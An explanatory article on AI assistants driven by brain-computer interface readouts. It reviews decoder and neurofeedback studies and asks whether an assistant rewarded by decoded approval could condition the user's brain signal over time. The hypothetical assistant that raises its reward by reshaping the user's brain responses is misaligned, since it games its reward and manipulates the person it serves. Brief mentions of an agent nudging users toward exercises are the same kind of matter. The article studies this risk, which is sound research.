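# AI assistants that shape the brain signals they are meant to obey

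## How an assistant can take orders or rewards from brain signals

A brain–computer interface records activity in a person's brain and turns it into input for a machine. Researchers developed the technology mainly for people who cannot speak or move, so they could pick letters or steer a cursor. More recently, engineers have connected these interfaces to AI systems, including robots that learn from an onlooker's brain responses, chatbots that adjust to a reader's attention, and speech prostheses that contain language models. Brains also learn from what follows their activity, so an assistant that acts on a brain signal may change that signal over time. How much the signal can change depends on what kind of signal it is and how the assistant uses it.

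### From brain activity to a number

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up the summed electrical activity of many neurons. It tracks changes within milliseconds, but the skull blurs the signal, and a blink or a clenched jaw can swamp it. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same activity produces. The signal is cleaner, but the equipment is usually bulky and needs a shielded room. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead and measures how much returns, which depends on the oxygen in the blood underneath. It fits in a headband and tolerates movement, but blood flow trails neural activity by several seconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also tracks blood oxygen, across the whole brain and in finer detail, but the person has to lie still in a scanner. Implanted electrodes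 can record individual neurons and give by far the best signal, but they require brain surgery.

A decoder is a program that estimates a mental state from brain recordings, and it learns to do so from labeled examples. Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, trained theirs by having each person watch a cursor make 600 random jumps around a grid with one corner marked as the target. They labeled jumps straight toward the target "correct" and jumps 135 degrees or more off course "incorrect", and left the jumps in between out of the training set. For each labeled jump, they divided the EEG from 50 to 450 milliseconds afterwards into eight time slices and averaged each slice at each of 64 electrodes, which gave 512 numbers. A standard method, linear discriminant analysis, then found a weight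 for each number so that the weighted sum fell on one side of zero for correct jumps and on the other side for incorrect ones.

The labels used to train such a program determine what it detects. Here they came from the geometry of the grid, so the decoder separates brain responses to on-course jumps from responses to off-course jumps. Calling its output "approval" or "satisfaction" is an interpretation.

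### A household assistant with a headband

Imagine software that runs a home. It plans meals, orders groceries, sets the heating and picks the music. Its user wears a headband, and a decoder turns the headband's recording into an estimate of approval. Nobody sells this product, but every part of it exists in some form. Six symbols describe it:

- *g*, the goal: what the user wants, for instance to eat less sugar this month.
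- *z*, the brain state: what is going on in the user's brain at a given moment.
- *x*, the recording: what the headband picks up of *z*.
- *p*, the readout: the decoder's output, here a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the user approves.
- *a*, the action the assistant takes.
- *s*, the stated instruction: what the user tells the assistant in words or by a deliberate command.

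In one round, the assistant takes an action *a*, such as proposing a dessert. The user's brain enters a state *z*, which depends on *a* and *g* but also on hunger, tiredness and street noise. The headband records *x*, and the decoder computes *p* = *f*(*x*). The assistant then picks its next action using *p* and *s*, without ever observing *g*. That action affects the next brain state, so the system is a closed loop.

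Suppose *p* drops to 0.2 when the dessert comes up. An assistant that treats the readout as a *command* cancels the dessert; a fixed rule links *p* to *a*, and nothing else changes. If the readout is a *reward*, the assistant uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behavior by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. It will then drift toward whatever actions tend to be followed by a high *p*. An assistant that treats the readout as *evidence* keeps a set of hypotheses about the goal and reweighs them by Bayes' rule:

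P(*g* | *p*, *s*) ∝ P(*p* | *g*, *s*) × P(*g* | *s*)

A low readout makes it more probable that the person wants less sugar, and also that they dislike this particular dessert. The size of each increase depends on how likely a low readout is under each hypothesis. Only the reward design makes a high *p* the assistant's goal.

Brain signals also differ in whether the person means to send them. *Current Status, Challenges, and Possible Solutions of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface* recounts one of the earliest EEG cursor experiments, in which people deliberately strengthened a brain wave called the mu rhythm to move a cursor up and weakened it to move the cursor down. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* defines passive interfaces as those in which the user does not try to control their brain activity. The headband's approval signal is meant to be passive.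 Some researchers value passive signals because people produce them involuntarily, though that does not establish whether they reflect what a person thinks more accurately.

### Readouts as commands

Deliberate commands through implants work best by a wide margin. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) follows a 45-year-old man with the motor neuron disease ALS, who has 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. As he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model assembles them into words from a 125,000-word vocabulary. He has used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, at an average of 56 words per minute. Word accuracy exceeds 99% on sentences the researchers asked him to say. In everyday use, he rated 92% of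 his sentences as at least mostly correct, a figure that includes sentences he had corrected by hand.

EEG carries much less information, so designers let software fill in the rest. *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (2024) describes EEGChat, which shows the user a set of keywords that each flicker with different timing. When the user pays attention to one keyword, a matching pattern appears over the visual cortex. The decoder uses that pattern to identify the keyword, and a language model expands it into a full sentence.

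AI copilots apply the same idea to movement. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested one on four people. An EEG decoder translated intended movements into motion of a cursor or robot arm, while a camera-based AI system inferred what the person was trying to do and helped. A participant paralyzed from the waist down used the arm to move four blocks in about six and a half minutes, a task he could not finish without the AI.

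When a copilot does this much of the work, it is hard to tell whose intention the robot carries out. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *NI-ACT*. They read the intended direction once from a short stretch of recorded activity in monkeys' motor cortex and passed it to a simulated robot arm facing three colored cubes. They trained the arm on every layout with each cube as the target in turn, so the camera image alone predicts the target only one time in three. With the neural signal, the arm grasped the intended cube in 81% of 132 new scenes. When the researchers swapped in activity from a trial with a different goal, the arm's behavior changed to match. Few other systems come with a check like this. The household assistant would need one too, changing only the readout to see whether the assistant's behavior changes with it.

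### Readouts as rewards

The oldest convincing closed loop with a passive signal is the cursor experiment by Zander and colleagues. After calibration, 16 people watched the cursor again, but now the decoder classified their response to each jump, and the program made directions that had drawn a "correct" response more probable. On a 4 by 4 grid, the cursor reached its target in a median of 13 jumps, against 27 for random movement and 10 for a simulation with a perfect decoder. On a 6 by 6 grid, the figures were 23, 90 and 14. The participants did not know that they had any influence, but they had been told to judge every jump as acceptable or not and to press a key. The system ignored the key presses. The readout served as a reward, and the direction probabilities it produced served as a model of what the person wanted, so the experiment covers two of the three uses. Zander and colleagues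 also warned that such systems can have an agenda of their own, and that designers should take care that it does not conflict with the user's intention.

The signal behind this work belongs to a family of responses that researchers have since used to train robots. An error-related potential is a brief, characteristic wave in the EEG that appears when a person notices a mistake, including a mistake by a machine. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, lays out the full recipe for a simulated arm that must pick up a can among obstacles:

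1. Take a two-second window of EEG from 32 electrodes.
2. Feed it to a small neural network that outputs the probability of an error response, *p*_err.
3. Compute the reward as 1 − *p*_err, so that the absence of an error response pays best. (This quantity plays the part of *p* in the headband example.)
4. Combine it with ordinary task rewards, such as a bonus for success and a penalty for collisions.
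5. Let a standard learning algorithm adjust the arm's behavior over 150 attempts of 1,000 steps each.

Decoder accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90% across 12 people. Late in training, the brain-trained arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% for an arm with a detailed hand-written reward and 0% for an arm with only the task rewards. Kim calls the brain-trained arm comparable to the hand-written version, which is generous given the 15-point gap, although results varied so much between runs that the gap is uncertain. Of the three weights Kim tried for the brain signal, the largest produced the best results.

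The EEG came from an existing dataset of twelve people who had watched a real robot years earlier. Kim replayed their recordings to the learner as if they were live. The experiment shows that a learner can use a reward this noisy. But because none of the twelve saw the simulated arm or the obstacles it had to avoid, the experiment cannot show that the arm learned how close anyone wanted it to pass by a cereal box, which is the kind of preference the thesis is meant to capture.

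*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports faster learning, for a seven-joint arm, again with decoders that the researchers had trained offline. An earlier feasibility study, *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, did use feedback from participants, three through EEG and three through a keyboard. The program turned their reactions into a reward function before training the robot.

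fNIRS is a slower alternative to error potentials, which last a fraction of a second, and it is closer to the imagined headband. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) describe a framework called NEURO-LOOP. They recorded 25 people with a forehead sensor while an agent moved a block with a robot arm, landed a spacecraft or played Flappy Bird. People sometimes steered and sometimes only watched. When they only watched, the agent started out competent and began to choose bad actions at a random point. The decoder summarized each window of roughly 5 to 7 seconds in 48 numbers, such as the mean and slope of the signal, and predicted how well the agent was doing.

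The decoder's average F1 score was 67% with two classes (good or bad), where chance was 50%, and 46% with three, where chance was 33%. F1 combines the share of the decoder's alarms that are right with the share of real cases it catches. These scores are for people whose data the decoder had already seen in training. On new people, the two-class scores fell to between 44% and 54%, which is chance level. They rose to between 52% and 57% after the decoder had trained on a fifth of the new person's data. The researchers also note that participants found it boring to watch the spacecraft and the bird. A household assistant would have the same problem, since most people pay little attention to a thermostat.

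The follow-up trained a robot. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, took the recordings of 21 people from the robot task and fed them, together with the robot's recorded moves, to a simulated arm that was learning to fetch a cube. They tried the decoded signal in three places: in the reward, in the order in which the learner revisits old experiences, and in the learner's estimate of how much future reward a move will bring (its Q-value). For the Q-value the adjustment has roughly this form:

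*q*′ = β(*q* + *c* · *m*)

where *q* is the current estimate, *c* the decoder's confidence in its verdict, *m* a typical value for moves of that class, and β an overall weight. This variant learned clearly faster than a robot with the same recorded moves and no brain signal. Adjusting the order of experiences helped a little. Adjusting the reward did almost nothing, which is awkward for the idea of brain activity as a reward in the strict sense, and sits oddly beside Kim's result. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, the gain shrank, so the decoded information was doing some of the work.

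However, that information was about the robot, because the training labels recorded whether its moves were close to optimal. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that this may differ from what the participant thought of a move. In the notation above, they assumed that every participant's *g* was the optimal policy's goal. That is reasonable for fetching a cube, but for dinner there is no optimal policy to supply the labels.

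### Readouts as evidence for a language model

Language-model assistants mostly use brain signals as background information. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (2025) describes NeuroChat, a tutor that computes an engagement score from three EEG frequency bands and uses it to adjust the difficulty, style and pace of its answers in real time.

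The most elaborate design so far is NeuroSkill, described in *NeuroSkill™* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2026). A consumer EEG headset sends its signal to an app on the user's computer, where a model pretrained on brain recordings converts each stretch of signal into a list of numbers, with similar stretches getting similar lists. The user labels these stretches in plain words ("working", "quick break"), and the app can search for past moments that resemble the present one. A language-model agent, called NeuroLoop but unrelated to the fNIRS project, searches these records during conversation. If the user types "I feel sad", the agent retrieves the current brain state and recent labels, writes a reply, and may propose a guided exercise. It can sometimes insist on the exercise, and the demonstration files always have it nudge the user toward an activity after the user mentions a state. *NeuroSkill™*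 describes the architecture in detail but reports no accuracy figures or user study, so how much the EEG adds to the typed words is unknown.

Other groups try to read approval itself from brain signals. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) trains a classifier of user satisfaction and uses its output to guide an image generator while it runs. *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs* finds that dissatisfaction with a chatbot's answer shows up early, as a brief dip in fast activity over the right side of the head, and satisfaction later, as a sustained rise in slow activity. Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, investigated whether EEG can reveal people's moral judgments and their detection of errors as they read. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes to record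 EEG from the paid raters whose judgments already train language models, on the grounds that the extra cost would be small. The brain signal would then serve as a reward again, this time for training a model that many people use.

### What decoders can read in late 2026

Decoding attempted speech through an implant is close to solved for the man in the study by Card and colleagues. Decoding text without surgery is much harder. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people with MEG for ten hours each while they typed, and got 39% of words wrong on average. The participants actually moved their fingers, the system does not yet run in real time, and its language model fills gaps with invented text. In one case reported in The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical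 implants*, the system decoded "cars are not allowed on this road" as "had she not fallen down the stairs". On a different task, ranking candidate words, Yang and Duan (2026) get the right word into the top ten about 64% of the time in *MEG2text*. EEG is much less accurate than MEG, and a headband that reads unspoken sentences is still far off. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), an earlier version of the typing system got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG.

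Approval was hard to decode in the closest published test to the household assistant, although it looks easier because it is a single yes or no. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) trained an "agreement" decoder on two people with a version of the 2016 cursor task. It reached 67% and 64% accuracy, where anything above 56% beats chance. They then applied it while the same people talked with an AI agent that completed sentences in fitting or jarring ways (soup that tastes of mold, for example). The output fluctuated throughout, with no clear response to the words that mattered, and it fluctuated in the same way when they ran the decoder continuously over its own training data. A decoder of this type works only if it is given the exact moment to analyze, which conversation rarely provides. A decoder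 of mental effort did better, and its output rose with the difficulty of a spelling game in one of two people.

Suppose the headband is right 65% of the time, for liked and disliked actions alike, and the user likes 80 of every 100 things the assistant does. The decoder would flag 13 of the 20 disliked actions but also 28 of the 80 liked ones, so about two-thirds of its signs of disapproval would be false. The 2016 cursor worked despite errors because it tried the same eight directions repeatedly, and the mistakes averaged out. A home assistant seldom gets to repeat the same action in the same situation often enough for that to happen.

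It is also unclear what the cursor signal reflects. The German research funder DFG's project record, *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, lists a 2019 follow-up whose title refers to first indications that salience (how much an event stands out) and valence (whether it is good or bad) involve separate processes in the cortex. A decoder could be picking up on either, and no current system reads *g* itself.

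Of the eight systems below, five close the loop with a living person, at least by design, and three work from existing recordings:

| System | Recording | Use of the readout | Can the system's actions affect the recorded brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zander and colleagues | EEG | Reward and evidence, passive | Yes, 16 people |
| Card and colleagues | Implant | Command, deliberate | Yes, one man, at home |
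| UCLA Samueli | EEG | Command with AI copilot | Yes, four people |
| NeuroChat | EEG | Evidence, passive | Yes, in real time |
| Kosmyna and Hauptmann | Wearable EEG | Evidence, passive | Yes by design, no user study |
| Kim | EEG | Reward, passive | No, replayed recordings |
| Santaniello and colleagues | fNIRS | Reward and value estimates, passive | No, replayed recordings |
| Li and colleagues | Implant, monkeys | Command | No, existing recordings |

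The robots that learn most heavily from passive brain signals learn from recordings, which stay the same whatever the robot does. These experiments therefore could not have shown whether such a robot would, over weeks, change the brain responses of the person it learns from.

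## How feedback trains a brain signal, with or without the person's knowledge

Suppose the household assistant's approval readout averages 0.5 in its first week and 0.7 in its eighth. The simplest explanation is that the assistant has improved. It now picks music the user likes, and each good choice *evokes* a brain state that raises the readout for a few seconds. Another possibility is *conditioning*, a lasting change in a response caused by what has repeatedly followed it. The user's brain would now produce the high-scoring activity more readily because something pleasant has often come just after it. Or a software update may have *refitted* the decoder, so that activity that used to score 0.5 now scores 0.7, although nothing in the brain has changed.

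In the notation of the headband example, evoking means that the action *a* briefly affects the brain state *z*. Conditioning changes how often *z* occurs in given circumstances, and the change outlasts the feedback. Refitting changes the decoder's function *f*. Running the first week's decoder on the eighth week's recordings would remove any effect of refitting. Recording the user in the same situations with the assistant switched off would remove any evoked effect. If the readout were still higher after both checks, conditioning would be a likely explanation, though the user's tastes might also have changed.

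Many interfaces deliberately refit their decoders while the user learns, a practice called co-adaptation. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography* (Hiremath, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which the user and the decoder take turns adapting. The user practices for about 15 minutes with a fixed decoder, then repeats the same attempted movements as consistently as possible for another 15 minutes so that the researchers can recalibrate it. A consumer device that updates its decoder in the background does not separate these steps. Unless the manufacturer keeps the old decoders, nobody can later tell how much of a rise came from the brain rather than the decoder.

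### Rewarding neurons

Operant conditioning is learning in which a response becomes more frequent because a reward follows it. In 1969 the neuroscientist Eberhard Fetz reported that it works on the firing of single neurons in the cortex. *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation* (Sitaram, Sanchez-Corzo and colleagues, 2024), a review that Fetz co-wrote, describes the early experiments. A monkey watched a meter whose needle showed how close its neural activity was to the threshold for a reward. When the experimenters changed which combination of neural and muscular activity moved the needle, the monkey soon changed its activity to match.

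Later experiments extended the method to groups of neurons and to the synchrony between them. Freely moving monkeys have learned with electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centers as the only feedback. In rodents, this learning seems to rely on changes in the connections between the cortex and the striatum, a deep structure involved in learning from reward. Suppressing activity in the surrounding basal ganglia can prevent it. People can learn this way too, and Hiremath and colleagues note that some gain control of a device without being aware of how they do it.

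Researchers still disagree about why neurofeedback works. According to the conditioning account, brain activity varies on its own and reward strengthens whatever activity came just before it, so the person needs no plan. In awareness theory, which came out of earlier research on training heart rate and other bodily responses, feedback teaches people to notice a faint inner sensation, and noticing it allows them to control it. If so, people who are good at telling their own states apart should also be good at controlling them, but Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans (2020) point out in *Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning* that this is not always the case. Dual-process theory combines the two ideas, with people first trying deliberate strategies, such as imagining a movement, and turning to their inner sensations when those fail.

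Sitaram and colleagues also summarize a mathematical version, which splits a person's mental action into a deliberate part and an automatic part. In letters that do not clash with the headband's, it looks like this:

*m*ₜ = *c* + *u*ₜ + noise

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *h*(*z*ₜ, *m*ₜ) + noise

*r*ₜ = *k*(*z*ₜ) + noise

The mental action *m* consists of a conscious strategy *c* and an automatic component *u*. This action and the current brain state determine the next brain state, and the brain state determines the reward *r*. The theories differ over how much reward can change *u* when *c* is missing. This matters for an everyday assistant because a user who is not trying to influence anything has no *c* to improve.

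In one experiment in the review, four groups spent two days learning to raise activity in a brain area that helps plan movement. The group that received only feedback improved significantly from the first day to the second, while the two groups told to imagine movements did not. Some of the other groups may have learned quickly on the first day and then leveled off, so the experiment does not show that strategies such as imagining movements are useless.

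Annicchiarico, Lotte and Mattout (2025), in *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training*, argue that simple conditioning does not easily explain why a trained change would carry over to situations without feedback. In their model, the person learns how mental actions lead to mental states and can still use that knowledge when the feedback stops. In their simulations, even perfect feedback did not guarantee good performance, and the trainee's prior beliefs made a considerable difference.

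### The picture puzzle

*Direct modulation of aberrant brain network connectivity through real-time NeuroFeedback* (Ramot, Kimmich and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates that people can learn to change a brain signal without knowing it. The participants were 17 autistic men and boys aged 15 to 25. Each lay in an fMRI scanner in front of a gray screen, and the researchers told him that it hid a picture and that he should try to reveal it. They called this a puzzle and said nothing about brain activity. In this method, called covert neurofeedback, the person does not know that brain activity controls the feedback.

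The computer tracked three small regions. Two were targets, one in the superior temporal sulcus, which helps people interpret others' behavior, and one in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. In earlier scans, activity in these two regions had been less correlated in autistic people than in others. The third was a control region in the parietal lobe, which the researchers wanted to separate from the targets. The training worked as follows:

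1. Every two seconds, the computer checked whether the signal in each region had risen or fallen since the previous measurement.
2. If both targets had moved in the same direction and the control region had moved in the opposite direction, one of 25 squares of the picture appeared, along with a cheerful sound.
3. After nine minutes the participant saw his score and could earn extra money by beating it in the next scan.

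Everyone did four such scans a day on four days within a little over a week. They finished two or three pictures per scan on average, or 800 to 1,200 squares in total, in less than two and a half hours of training.

To measure learning, the researchers calculated a composite score for each day:

*C* = *r*(target 1, target 2) − ½ [*r*(target 1, control) + *r*(target 2, control)]

where *r* is the correlation between two regions' signals. From the first day to the fourth, *C* rose by 0.19 on average, and it rose in 15 of the 17 participants. The correlation between the two targets went up by 0.11, and the correlation between the first target and the control region went down by 0.13. The second target and the control region barely changed. The number of finished puzzles did not change significantly either, so the participants' own scores would not have revealed that anyone was learning.

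*C* also rose at rest. In rest scans taken before the day's training, it was 0.10 higher on the fourth day than on the first. Fifteen of the participants came back between 5 and 56 weeks later, and their resting *C* was still 0.11 above where it had started. Those who returned later had kept as much of the increase as those who returned earlier.

A comparison group of 10 non-autistic participants did the same puzzle with two of the regions swapped, so they earned squares when activity in the superior temporal sulcus moved with the parietal region and against the somatosensory cortex. Only 4 of the 10 changed in the trained direction, which is about what chance would produce. But this group differed from the autistic group in diagnosis, size and the pattern it had to learn, and in typical brains, activity in the superior temporal sulcus and the parietal region doesn't usually move together.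 The failure could be due to the people or to the pattern. A group of autistic participants with unrelated feedback would have been a better comparison. Reviewers raised the unequal groups and different training in the letter that eLife published with *Direct modulation of aberrant brain network connectivity through real-time NeuroFeedback*. In response, the researchers compared the non-autistic group with only the 10 autistic participants who had changed least, and the difference was still significant.

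Two other results make it unlikely that time in the scanner alone caused the change. Ramot and colleagues searched the whole brain for the area whose correlation with one target had changed most relative to the control region, and found it at the other target. Nineteen people from an earlier study, who were scanned twice about 13 months apart without training, showed no significant change.

The benefits for the participants are much less certain. Their parents filled out a questionnaire on social difficulties before and after, and the average score got slightly worse, from 69.8 to 71.6, though the difference could be chance. Participants whose connectivity changed more tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.56), but only after the researchers excluded two outliers. With them included, the correlation was 0.26 and no longer significant.

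None of the participants guessed what the puzzle was about. One thought it tested focus, and another thought he had to be less excited for the pieces to appear. They reported blinking in rhythm, recalling memories, staring at the empty squares and, in one case, working on an English assignment. The researchers had statistically removed the effects of breathing, heartbeat and head movement from the scans before calculating the correlations, so these strategies probably do not explain the result.

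### Four kinds of training

The puzzle players were trying hard to control something, though they did not know what. In an earlier experiment, the participants were not trying to control anything. Ramot, Grossman and colleagues (2016), in *Covert neurofeedback without awareness shapes cortical network spontaneous connectivity*, told 16 people that the study was meant to map the brain's response to rewards. The participants lay with their eyes closed and heard pleasant and unpleasant sounds that earned or cost them money. They only had to press a button to show which kind they had heard. In fact, the sounds depended on which of two visual areas was more active, one that responds to faces or one that responds to places. Each ten-minute scan contained about 100 sounds, and everyone did 25 scans over five days.

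Ten of the 16 heard more pleasant sounds than unpleasant ones. That is weak evidence, since 16 coin tosses produce ten or more heads about 23% of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that the result is not significant. Their stronger evidence is that the balance between the two areas improved from the rest scan before training to the one after it in those ten people, but not in the other six. Still, nobody got significantly better from one day to the next. *Neurofeedback*, a 2024 article on the technique's potential for abuse, cites the experiment as part of the growing evidence that neurofeedback can covertly alter brain patterns. The puzzle experiment supports that conclusion much better than this one does.

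Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans use three questions to sort experiments like these. Is the person trying to influence the feedback? Does the person know that brain activity drives it? And does the person have a strategy from the instructions or the setting? The answers give four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Trying to influence the feedback? | Knows that brain activity drives it? | Has a suggested strategy? | Example |
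|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, overt, cued | Yes | Yes | Yes | Imagine moving a hand to raise a bar on a screen |
| Active, overt, uncued | Yes | Yes | No | Make a disk grow "somehow" |
| Active, covert | Yes | No | No | The picture puzzle |
| Passive, covert | No | No | No | The pleasant and unpleasant sounds |

Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans use this table to argue that most training described as "implicit" is not very implicit. In decoded neurofeedback, the reward depends on how closely brain activity matches a pattern that a decoder has learned. Researchers have used this method to shift how much people like certain faces. Participants usually do not know what the pattern stands for, but they know that the feedback comes from their brain, and the experimenters ask them to make an effort. In 2020, the two researchers knew of only one human experiment in the passive covert category, the one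 with the sounds.

They also distrust the usual evidence that participants were unaware. Experimenters mostly ask at the end, when people may have forgotten a hunch or think it not worth mentioning. A better test would have people repeatedly guess their own brain state during training and rate their confidence. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans also cite a reason for caution from outside neurofeedback, a meta-analysis that found no evidence that people acquire conditioned fear without knowing which event predicts the shock. The puzzle players' guesses were so far from the truth that it is hard to believe they had worked out the rule, but they could still have stumbled on a mental habit that worked and repeated it without being able to describe it.

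An everyday assistant does not fit neatly into any of the four rows. People who buy a headband know that it reads their brain, so the training is overt, but they want dinner and music and are not trying to regulate anything, so it is also passive. Dobrushina, Vlasova and colleagues describe the closest experiment in *Modulation of Intrinsic Brain Connectivity by Implicit Electroencephalographic Neurofeedback* (2020). For half an hour, 52 volunteers watched a rocket fly through tunnels. In one group, very slow changes in each person's EEG set the rocket's speed; in the other, a random signal did. The volunteers knew about both possibilities, were not told to control the rocket, and afterwards did not know which group they had been in. Connections between several brain networks changed more in the group with real feedback. However, no speed counted as good or bad, so the session did not reward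 any particular pattern. The experiment therefore suggests that a passive loop can alter a brain, but does not show that it can push a chosen signal in a chosen direction.

A user's place in the table can also change. Someone who notices that the assistant drops a plan whenever they feel irritated may start making themselves irritated on purpose, which makes the training active from then on. Someone who forgets about the headband, or never understood what it does, is close to the passive covert row.

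### People who do not learn and patterns that resist training

Many people never learn to control their brain signals. Hiremath and colleagues cite a study in which an estimated 15–30% of participants did not reach proficient control. In *Towards Network-Based Neurofeedback of Visual Areas to Enhance Visual Perception* (2026), trained participants heard a tone that rose as connections to their visual areas strengthened, but only some learned to strengthen them. Studies with implanted electrodes have not reported such failures, but they usually include only a few people.

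Sham-controlled trials, in which some participants receive feedback unrelated to their own brain activity, have raised doubts about neurofeedback as a treatment. Any benefit those participants report must come from expectation, attention or the passage of time. Annicchiarico and colleagues call the evidence for clinical benefits scarce and fragile, and note several studies of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in which the effects could not be shown to be greater than placebo. Dobrushina and colleagues cite a high-quality trial with a more favorable result for one type of EEG training in children with ADHD.

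These trials mostly test whether patients get better. An assistant could condition a signal without anyone getting better, as the puzzle seems to have done, so disappointing clinical results are only limited reassurance. Sham groups are just as necessary for showing that the signal itself responds to feedback, because a recording can also change as people relax, get bored and get used to the equipment.

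The brain's own organization sets another limit. Neurons do not fire independently. On a graph with one axis for each recorded neuron, the combined activity at any moment is a single point, and in practice the points stay close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, which neuroscientists call a manifold. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys move a cursor with their neural activity and then changed the rule that linked the two. If the new rule required activity on the existing manifold, the monkeys adapted within a session. If it required activity off the manifold, they had great difficulty. In the University of Pittsburgh's *A Pitt discovery about learning comes full circle*, Aaron Batista, one of the researchers, describes building such new patterns as "a slow, gradual process", but according to Sitaram and colleagues, monkeys can usually learn them in several days.

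Erica Busch, Nicholas Turk-Browne and colleagues have since found the same limit in people. In *Accelerated learning of a noninvasive human brain-computer interface via manifold geometry*, participants in an fMRI scanner steered an avatar through a virtual world with activity in brain regions that support navigation. They got used to the system in less than an hour, according to DigiconAsia's *Researchers develop fast non-invasive brain-computer interface using brain geometry* (2026). The researchers then changed the mapping between brain activity and movement. Participants regained control only when the new mapping fit the natural structure of their brain activity. Since the monkeys needed days, the participants may have failed partly because they had so little practice.

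The limit may also help explain why the non-autistic puzzle players did not learn, since their feedback rewarded a combination that is unusual in a typical brain. But it offers a headband's user little protection, because an approval decoder is trained on responses that people already produce. The activity it scores highly is therefore normal for the brain, and an assistant would only have to make it more frequent.

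Some of the signals that assistants use seem trainable. The error positivity is a late part of the brain's response to a mistake, and it is related to the signals that researchers have used to teach robots. Neuroscience News' *BCI Neurofeedback Amplifies Brainwaves to Detect Micro-Errors* reports on an experiment in which feedback on this wave amplified it and made people better at detecting small mismatches between their movements and what they saw.

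### Would ordinary help be enough?

Scanner experiments are well suited to conditioning. The reward comes every few seconds, it depends on little except the measured activity, and the participant has nothing else to do. At home, the assistant's help comes more slowly and less often, and much of it would have come regardless of the brain signal.

Feedback may work even when it arrives several seconds late. Because fMRI tracks blood flow, the reward in the sound experiment came 4 to 6 seconds after the brain activity that triggered it, and the puzzle had a similar lag. An EEG headband could trigger a change of music sooner. Sitaram and colleagues regard the effect of delay as an open question. They cite one study in which feedback after about 20 seconds worked better than continuous feedback for people using mental imagery, and a simulation in which intermittent feedback suited automatic learning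 better. Neither result is much evidence about delays of minutes or hours. If an approving response leads the assistant to order groceries that arrive the next day, the person has had hundreds of other thoughts by then, and the brain has no obvious way to link the delivery to that response. An earlier message saying "I've ordered the berries" would be a more plausible reward.

Assistants would also deliver rewards more slowly. If the household assistant does 20 things a day that depend on the readout, it needs 40 to 60 days to deliver as many rewards as a puzzle player received. A tutor like NeuroChat that adjusts its answers once a minute, for an hour a day, would need two to three weeks. But the puzzle players got six to eight squares a minute, and it is unclear whether the same number spread over weeks would have the same effect. When people learn to control a brain signal deliberately,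 the amount of training they need can vary widely. Hiremath and colleagues describe five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain who learned to steer a cursor in 12 to 36 minutes, and another person with implanted electrodes who gained full control of a robot arm after 66 days of training.

Much of the assistant's help does not depend on the readout, and this probably weakens the effect most. Conditioning requires that a reward be more likely after the response than without it. The decoder in the earlier example is right 65% of the time, so if the assistant helps whenever the readout is high, help follows 65% of approving states and 35% of the others, a difference of 30 percentage points. If on half of all occasions the assistant helps regardless of the readout, because the user asked or because it is six o'clock, the figures become 82.5% and 67.5%, and the difference shrinks to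 15 points. Animals can learn from rewards that come only some of the time, and habits acquired that way can be slow to fade, but Sitaram and colleagues describe research on such contingencies in neurofeedback as limited.

The assistant's design also affects which response it would strengthen. An assistant that does more pleasant things after a high readout rewards approval. But if it treats a low readout as a command to cancel something, such as an unwanted dessert, it rewards disapproval, because the user's annoyance removes its cause. If conditioning works at all in such a system, the user could become easier to annoy over time, or at least produce low readouts more readily.

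If an ordinary assistant did train a signal, the change might last. The puzzle players kept most of their change for months. *The Day-After Effect* (Harmelech, Preminger and colleagues, 2013) reports that a single session of intense activation in one brain area altered patterns of resting activity over the long term. The sound experiment, by contrast, produced no significant improvement from day to day, and Sitaram and colleagues write that changes in behavior after neurofeedback typically fade. Fading matters less for an assistant in daily use than for a treatment, because the rewards continue.

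Some researchers have already used help as a reward. In *Modulating the sense of agency in functional neurological disorder*, participants controlled a cursor in a game that became easier when activity rose in a brain region linked to the sense of being in control. A considerate assistant does something close to this. But after each minute of play, participants also saw a thermometer showing their brain activity, and the study had no sham group, so it cannot show the effect of the help alone.

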